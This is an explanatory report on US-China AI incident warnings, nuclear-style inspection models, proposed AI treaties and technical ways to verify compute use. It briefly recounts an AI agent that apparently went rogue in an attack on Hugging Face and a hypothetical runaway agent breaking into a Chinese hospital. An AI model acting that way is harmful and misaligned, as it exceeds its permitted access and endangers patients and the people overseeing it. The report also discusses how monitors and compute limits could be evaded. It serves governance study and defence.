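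The warning also needs a named office to receive it, with technical staff on duty at all hours, since noon in Washington is about midnight in Beijing. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. But in the hospital case, an engineer in Beijing who can telephone Chengdu would be more useful than Xi. The office must be willing to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, but Beijing declined.

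Chinese rules already give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, so Beijing may hear from the hospital before it hears from Washington. But it won't know where the attack came from or how to stop it. If the deadline for a warning starts only when the company is sure its agent was responsible, the warning could come too late, as it would have with Hugging Face, but starting the deadline at the first suspicion will produce mistakes. The two countries could instead require a short alert within hours, giving the time, the network addresses involved and any way to block the agent, followed by a full report some days later.

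Secrecy is harder to manage. The hospital's engineers need to know how the agent got in, but it may have used a previously unknown flaw in common software, which American hospitals may also run. Washington would give a rival a means of attack if it described the flaw to Beijing before the manufacturer repaired it, but keeping quiet would leave the hospital exposed. It could send the blocking instructions at once and the details after the repair, though patients might suffer in the meantime. Model weights and training methods can stay secret. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

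Finally, Beijing will want to know whether this was an accident. Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks, but the hospital's staff cannot tell which they are facing. China could ask for the agent's logs, but the agent or a government could have falsified them. An outside investigator would be more convincing. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. The United States and China have not announced any investigator that both would trust.

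### What earlier warning systems achieved

Journalists often compare the planned channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline was a teleprinter link, not a red telephone. Each government promised to maintain the equipment on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to report anything.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a closer match. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion. It covers civilian accidents, including those at private facilities, but countries can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

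| | 1963 hotline | 1986 convention | US-China channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a country must report | Never; leaders decide | When a release of radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety | After "serious incidents", not yet defined |
| Deadline | None | "Forthwith" | "Prompt", with no time limit |
| Who receives the report | The other country's leader | Countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Not announced |
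| Sensitive details | Leaders choose what to send | Countries can supply information in confidence | Not announced |
| Questions about a report | Leaders may ask | The reporting country must answer promptly where practicable | Not announced |

The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967, when the American and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate. The Soviets therefore didn't have to guess whether the United States was joining the war. An AI channel could prevent similar guesswork if a runaway agent looked like a military attack.

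The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and its record is mixed. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan sent reports to the IAEA, but within a week the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for better information. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive cloud of ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to a Russian nuclear plant, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country admitted responsibility.

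The second case should worry anyone who wants a similar convention for AI, because radiation is much easier to trace than an AI agent. Investigators used wind patterns to trace the radiation towards the Urals, even though nobody had admitted responsibility. An agent can work through rented computers in several countries, so a government that keeps quiet about an AI accident is less likely to be found out.

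### Does notification constrain anyone?

Sceptics can object that a country may report every accident promptly and go on taking the same risks. A duty to report would not require it to pause training, add a safeguard or let in an inspector. The Trump administration seems not to want such requirements. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

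The objection is right about the message itself. But a government can't report accidents it never hears about, so it would need a law requiring its companies to disclose them. Regulators would then learn which companies keep having accidents and could act against them at home. In the trust dilemma, honest reports could also give each side some evidence that the other takes the danger seriously, although they would not prove that it was holding back. Former American officials see a more selfish benefit in talks, which they think give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can presumably see this too, which gives them a reason to say little.

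A government that had ordered an attack might also use the channel to report it as an accident, hoping to avoid retaliation. This is one more reason to give the recipient a right to ask questions.

For eight years, the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline but no duty to use it. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. The hotline gave them a ready means of carrying out the agreement, but did not cause it.

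## Could an international agency inspect AI development as nuclear and chemical sites are inspected?

A warning system relies on the country that had the accident to report it honestly. Inspectors would let other countries check for themselves. The US-China arrangements of September 2026 include no verification or enforcement and so are not arms control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). People who want inspections usually have in mind the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites worldwide. Guterres supported a similar organisation for AI as early as 2023, according to Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which includes a draft treaty.

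### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it carries out most of its inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. In return, they may buy and use civilian nuclear technology, and the agency helps them with reactor safety, cancer treatment and crop research. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) promised to negotiate towards disarmament. They let the agency inspect civilian facilities that they choose, but not their weapons.

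Safeguards, as the agency calls its system of checks, work in five steps:

1. The government declares what nuclear material the country has and where, sends the agency the design of each facility, and reports later changes.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, much as a shop does of its stock, and regularly measure what is actually there.
3. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that nobody can easily move material between visits without leaving evidence.
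4. Inspectors visit the plant, count and weigh items, measure radiation, take samples and compare the results with the operator's books.
5. The agency's director general reports to its Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it refers the case to the UN Security Council.

The accounts rest on a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

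Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and has 317 kg left. It should have 320 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. That 3 kg may have been stolen, or it may be residue in the pipes or a measurement error. The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect a loss of that size within a month if the material is ready to use, and within three months if it is still inside spent fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 and the deadline is a year.

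Accounting alone can't meet these targets everywhere. At a plant that separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% would come to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Such plants also need seals, cameras and resident inspectors.

All five steps start from what a government declares. In the 1980s Iraq passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors regularly visited. Other countries learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a country declares much more and lets inspectors into places they would not normally visit, often at a day's notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there for traces of uranium, which are very hard to clean away. An AI agency would need similar powers, because a government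 that planned to cheat would be unlikely to declare the data centre it meant to use.

### Missiles, chemicals, germs and two neighbours

Four other inspection arrangements differ from nuclear safeguards in what inspectors count, who the inspectors are and what stays secret.

| Arrangement | What inspectors count | Who inspects | What stays secret | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles, launchers and bases | Each side's own officials | Warheads and guidance systems, which the owner could remove first | 2,692 missiles destroyed; collapsed in 2019 |
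| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Weapons, and listed chemicals above set amounts | An international agency | Business and military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons | All declared stockpiles destroyed; no challenge inspection ever |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Nothing | Nobody | Whatever a country chooses | A large secret Soviet programme |
| ABACC, 1991 | Nuclear material | Argentines in Brazil and Brazilians in Argentina, alongside the IAEA | Centrifuge designs | Still at work |

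The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made the SS-25, a legal missile with a stage that looked much like one from the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore X-rayed containers leaving the factory to identify the missile inside without taking it apart.

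*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Hickey's study of the INF Treaty, concludes that AI inspectors will likewise need a technical way to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. They will also need to keep their access. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and Russia denied it, neither country had the right to visit the other's sites to settle the question. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

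The Chemical Weapons Convention covers far more countries. Its 193 parties declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of all of it, ending with the last American munitions in July 2023. Its inspectors also visit private chemical plants. If one country suspects another of hiding weapons, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host may cover equipment and lock away papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

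No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even against Syria, whose forces kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013. A country that demands one may have to reveal how it learned of the suspected violation, will look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and can expect an accusation in return. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some countries from cheating, but nobody can say how many.

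The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government attributed the deaths to contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. Countries later spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001 because it thought visits would miss violations and expose legitimate secrets. Inspectors would often have had to judge a tank owner's intentions, because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and data centres raise the same difficulty.

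Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes outside the NPT, including secret plants for enriching uranium. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's experts inspect the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects the sites and reaches its own conclusions. Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much inspectors could see. They eventually compromised. Neighbours can evidently inspect each other without giving up every industrial secret. But relations between Argentina and Brazil were already improving before they founded ABACC. Their presidents had shown each other the secret plants in the late 1980s, after both countries had returned to civilian rule. The United States and China would have to begin inspections without a similar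 improvement in relations.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for inspecting AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. Its researchers think that if companies soon built superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, the result would probably be human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the plan, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets it out in fifteen articles. Every country, including the United States and China, would stop training more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, but people would keep using existing ones.

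The draft sorts training by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports the plan and all the training code in advance; the agency may refuse, monitor or pause the work |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

If the agency does not answer a report within 30 days, the country may go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline. Its council can allow larger projects by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

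These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs and a limit set too high could not be corrected later.

The next articles apply nuclear accounting to chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), move it to a declared site and send the agency a register. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so that inspectors could watch. Even a broken chip would count until the agency had certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

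The draft's figures make 16 chips a reasonable threshold. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so someone with only a few chips could not quickly train a banned model. But the same 16 chips could pass 10²² operations in about a week, so owners of small clusters could easily evade the duty to report.

The draft provides for continuous checks at declared sites, because knowing where the chips are would not show what they are doing. These checks might include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If the agency couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule is sensible if safety comes first, but expensive while the technical methods are immature.

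Unlike nuclear safeguards, the draft also restricts research. Countries would ban or monitor work on better training methods, new kinds of AI and more efficient AI chips. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that the limits on chips would fail without them because training needs less and less computing power. At the rate they cite, about threefold a year, a single H100 could do more after three years than 16 can do today. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so tracking them would be possible, though unwelcome.

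### Who could order a surprise visit?

Under the draft treaty, any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. A majority of the agency's Executive Council would have to approve it, and the host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would accept at most 20 such visits a year unless the council changed the number.

Countries could take years to agree on the number of inspections alone. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides never agreed on a number, and they had other differences too. That summer they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect without inspecting the other's territory.

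A challenge inspection would be harder to launch under this draft than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, but an AI inspection would need a majority in favour. If countries have never used the easier procedure, they may not use the harder one either. The 24-hour delay before an inspection would also give a technician time to delete a large data centre's records, although nobody could dismantle the centre itself unnoticed in that time. The draft allows officials to watch the site during the delay and search people and vehicles as they leave, but this would not stop anyone deleting files.

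The council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected countries. Each would have one vote and no veto, so a majority could send inspectors to an American or Chinese military data centre even if that country's government objected. Scher and colleagues would instead start with a council of two, the United States and China, which others could join later. A majority of two requires both members, so each would have a veto. Both powers would therefore want to keep watching each other by satellite and other means, which the plan encourages. The plan also promises asylum to whistleblowers, which is useful given how much the world learned from Pasechnik.

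If the council found a country in breach, it could order extra monitoring, make the country surrender chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which might include sabotage or military strikes. A country could leave on a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

Inspectors might detect a violation too late to stop it. Running together at half their top speed, 100,000 H100s would pass the treaty's limit in under six hours and reach a hundred times the limit in a little over three weeks. The IAEA allows itself a month to detect missing plutonium. Scher and colleagues accept that a breakout would be quick because the chips would still exist. They estimate that if countries scrapped the chips and the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They would keep the chips so that people can keep using current AI,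 and rely on firm enforcement to deter a breakout.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder system in which companies could keep developing more powerful models but would have to submit to audits above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes would test each model periodically during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms would check how well each company protected its secrets and managed risk. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the company's home country would have to make it pause.

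The institutes would set and revise the threshold. That would spare negotiators a difficult argument, because the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Cloud computing companies would report how much compute their customers used. Governments would search customs records, financial records and satellite data for undeclared projects, and might let an international body carry out inspections to reduce suspicion.

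| | MIRI's draft | The conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| When oversight begins | At 10²² FLOP, or with more than 16 H100s in one cluster | At a threshold that the safety institutes set |
| What stops a project | Going above 10²⁴ FLOP, or an order from the agency | A finding of unacceptable risk |
| Who examines it | International inspectors | National institutes and private auditors |
| Surprise inspections | Up to 20 a year in each country | Possible, with the details left open |
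| Research | Some banned, some monitored | No ban |
| Who enforces a pause | The developer's country, with other countries ready to step in | The developer's country |

The conditional treaty would place fewer demands on companies but much heavier ones on their examiners. No tester can yet show that a model is safe, whereas a nuclear inspector with a good scale can show that 3 kg of material is missing. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's admission that its evaluations cannot certify safety. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model able to answer questions about biology can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. A company ordered to pause could therefore dispute what the test proved. The institutes could shift the burden of proof to the developer by demanding a "safety case", in which the developer must show with evidence that risks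 stay below set limits. Researchers have only begun to work out what such evidence should look like.

The examiners would also work for the governments whose companies they examined. Deep access to a model may require a security clearance, so an American institute might be the only one allowed to look inside an American model, and other countries would have to accept its findings. The institute would be tempted to avoid findings that could lead to an order to pause, since a pause could help Chinese companies catch up, and China would have the same temptation when examining its own companies' models.

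MIRI's draft is easier to verify, because inspectors can measure compute more reliably than they can judge danger. But it would also stop many harmless projects, and few governments would accept that unless they already shared MIRI's fears. The conditional treaty could attract more signatures but would be much easier to evade, since a government that wanted its company to continue could judge the risk acceptable.

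### Are chips like plutonium?

Both treaties assume that inspectors can treat AI hardware somewhat like nuclear material. In one way, chips are easier to account for, because they can be counted exactly and can carry serial numbers. If a data centre declares 100,000 chips, inspectors should find exactly 100,000, with no measurement error. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, which is one of the limits on the comparison that Hatz takes from a study by Sastry and colleagues. They also keep no traces of past use. An inspector can wipe a wall and find uranium particles from work done long ago, but can't tell from a chip's appearance whether it trained a forbidden model last month.

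Inventory accounting doesn't work for model weights. Plutonium taken from a plant is missing from its stock, but copying a set of weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. Once many people have copies of a dangerous model, no agency can recover them. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop anyone from training such models, and readers can accept this part of their argument even if they reject the rest of the plan.

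Nuclear inspectors can also measure how close material is to military use. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bomb makers want about 90%. A briefing from Uppsala University (2026) contrasts sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors who find sarin have found a violation, but AI inspectors would have to decide whether a capability was dangerous. Training compute is the nearest thing AI has to an enrichment level, but the capabilities that a given amount of compute can produce change as methods improve.

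An AI agency's rules would have to change as quickly as the technology. Uppsala University puts the cycle of new AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, while the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. Its members first added to the convention's lists of controlled substances in November 2019, 20 months after a Novichok nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury. MIRI's draft would let the agency's director-general change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. This could work, but it would give one official unusual power over a very large industry.

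International inspectors already visit private companies' sites. The OPCW has inspected private chemical plants for decades, and the IAEA inspects privately owned reactors. These precedents weaken the objection, which sceptics often raise, that private companies lead AI development whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. A government can require its companies to admit inspectors, though getting it to open its own military computers would be much harder.

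### Would the great powers submit to inspection?

Nuclear safeguards apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI and are both exempt from compulsory inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty offers countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. A similar offer of access to chips might persuade a country that has none, but it would give these two countries little reason to accept inspectors, especially the United States, which already has plenty of chips.

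In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, an early attempt to put the great powers under the same control as everyone else. An international body would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they warn that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. MIRI's draft is fairer in that respect because it would stop both countries from advancing, but the country with the better models when it was signed could keep using them.

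Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" say AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to make governments agree on the danger. Shared fear probably helps, but the NPT wasn't signed until 23 years after Hiroshima. Governments may agree sooner on some narrow points. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage observes that people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to create. He thinks an agency may eventually be necessary to hold countries to such baseline rules but could not settle their wider rivalries.

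Supporters of inspection say that critics should compare individual tools rather than whole institutions. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate nuclear programmes for their use in AI. Baker, another scholar in Hatz's review, argues that the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check.

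Baker's two conditions matter because the verification methods aren't ready. Jeremie Harris, who has interviewed arms control negotiators, expects a serious accident to push Trump and Xi towards an emergency deal. But in his interview with Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he said the United States does not yet have the technology to be confident that China had stopped. Supporters can fairly answer that this is a reason to fund the research now.

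Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds. Scholars can use it to describe a rivalry precisely, find out what would fail, and get a hearing for ambitious ideas, even if AI does not resemble uranium. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that an agency modelled on the IAEA would work.

### Finding inspectors, and a place to begin

Even two willing governments would have trouble hiring inspectors. Uppsala University reports that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Inspectors would also be tempted to go easy on the companies they inspect, which would be their most likely next employers. The OPCW adds to its own difficulties by limiting staff to seven years' service. One remedy is to give the experts interesting work. *Governing dual-use technologies*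 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a joint research programme might attract technical talent to the body overseeing an agreement.

Governments may inspect each other's AI development before an international agency does. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 inspection and compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms that involved two parties, the parties checked each other. Agreements among many countries used outside bodies more often, but the parties did the checking in 53% of those mechanisms. The study recommends starting with bilateral arrangements under which governments oversee laboratories, and preparing an international inspectorate for later. That approach suits the United States and China, because neither government is likely to trust a new agency with its most sensitive sites before its own experts have seen the other side's.

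Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as political support grows. The IAEA's history gives some support for this approach, since the agency had been operating for 13 years before the NPT came into force. But they warn that during any delay, companies will keep installing chips that inspectors would later have to find, and governments may start building secret data centres.

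## Can a country's AI development be checked without exposing its secrets?

An American inspector at a Chinese data centre would want evidence that the chips there weren't training a forbidden model. China would want to keep the inspector from learning how its permitted models work. The models' weights are the main worry, but a data centre also holds company code and customers' messages. American companies would worry just as much about a Chinese inspector.

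*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into checking a country's claims about how it uses its compute and making sure it does nothing else with it. Inspectors would need to find out how many AI chips the country has, what those chips are doing and whether the country is hiding anything. Researchers have plausible methods for all of this for large projects in declared data centres, but most of the methods need more work and hardly any have been tested against a skilled opponent.

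### How many chips does a country have?

Large training runs need a lot of chips. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of an Nvidia H100, and averages 40% of that speed for 100 days. It performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 29,000 chips. (The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much.) At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts, as much as a small town.

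Better training methods make the inspectors' job harder every year. If efficiency triples yearly, then after three years developers could get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 1,070 chips drawing three-quarters of a megawatt. If a register had lost track of 5,000 chips, they would be too few for one such project today but enough for four in three years.

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. A registry would give each chip an identity number when it left the factory, then record every sale and move until the chip was destroyed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching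 for secret data centres. Few factories make the chips, but a data centre can stand almost anywhere, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one large one. In the simplest version of their plan, which needs no new technology, inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave.

Any registry would start with gaps. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the speed assumed above, those chips would be enough for 15 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure may be much lower, but even a fifth as many would be enough for three.

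A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must come from a chip less than 1,500 km away. Using several servers can narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Governments may prefer this method to a site visit because it reveals only a rough position. But it works only if the key stays secret even when a hostile government owns the chip.

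Nvidia already checks the locations of its chips to help enforce American export controls. Its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company will require foreign "neoclouds", which rent out AI chips, to install the tool, and it plans to visit customers' sites after delivery. In Congress, the proposed Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking for exported AI chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee approved the act in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version of it.

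A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November lets American officials count chips in two more places. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that factories anywhere now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the department has cleared the designer. Sellers also need a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

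These are still tools that one country uses against another. They may help the United States find chips in Malaysia, but a treaty registry would also have to give China information about chips in Texas, which these tools don't do.

Electricity records and satellites can help inspectors find unregistered chips, because large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from space. Ansari thinks rough detection of this kind is already possible. These methods can help inspectors choose which building to visit, but they can't show what its computers are doing, which might be climate modelling or bond pricing rather than AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

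### What are the chips doing?

Checks could begin before training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body of any large training run, and cloud companies would confirm the notice before renting out the chips. That would reveal who was training large models, and where, but somebody would still have to check that the notices were true.

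Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", which is similar to how nuclear inspectors keep track of plutonium. A data centre's operator lists every job, the chips it used and how long it took. Inspectors confirm that the list is accurate, then work out whether the time left unaccounted for would be enough for a violation.

A data centre with 100,000 of the chips described above provides 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the operator can account for 95% of that time, the remaining 12 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspectors could then rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵. A lower threshold requires much more complete accounting. Under MIRI's draft treaty, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would have to account for 99.7% of the time.

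Nobody could re-run every job on the list, because that would take a second data centre as large as the first. Inspectors can pick jobs at random instead. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are. By their figures, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false record if only 0.1% were false.

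The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false record, and that the operator can't change a record after learning which ones the inspectors have picked. Also, one per cent of the computing at the 100,000-chip site would be 2.4 million chip-hours, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times MIRI's limit. To be 95% sure of catching a violation of that limit, inspectors would need a little over 1,000 checks, which still seems manageable.

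Training is easiest to check in pieces. At regular intervals, the developer saves the model's weights and records which data it used since the last save. A checker loads one saved version, repeats the next stretch of training with the same data and compares the result with the next saved version. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the checker has to allow small differences but not large ones. Ansari lists this method, "proof of training", among those that still need research.

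Sensors could monitor the chips between checks. Scher and colleagues defend continuous monitoring by noting that the IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. The electric current an AI chip draws is a useful signal because it varies with the chip's work.

In the preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (24 November 2026), Kimpson tested on one Nvidia H200 chip whether its supply current could reveal hidden training. He fixed a probe to the chip's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He showed a detection program only readings from permitted activity, which was answering users' requests or standing idle. The program then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when he had disguised the training in one of five ways. In a continuous test, it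 caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

Kimpson reports that earlier studies in 2026 reached accuracies of 97% and 98% with programs trained on examples of forbidden work. Those programs did worse against some disguises that were missing from those examples. His method avoids this problem by looking for anything unlike the declared work. But it needs a complete and genuine recording of the declared work to start from, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

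This is a good result for one chip running a small model. But if every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips, and nobody has shown how well that works when thousands of chips train one model.

Inspectors could also arrange the data centre to make forbidden work impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers a customer needs to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could answer questions but not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This is one of the more practical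 ideas because it needs only small changes to existing equipment, but newer training methods need less communication between chips, which could make it less effective. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though those models are far behind the most advanced ones.

### How could inspectors check a rule without seeing the model?

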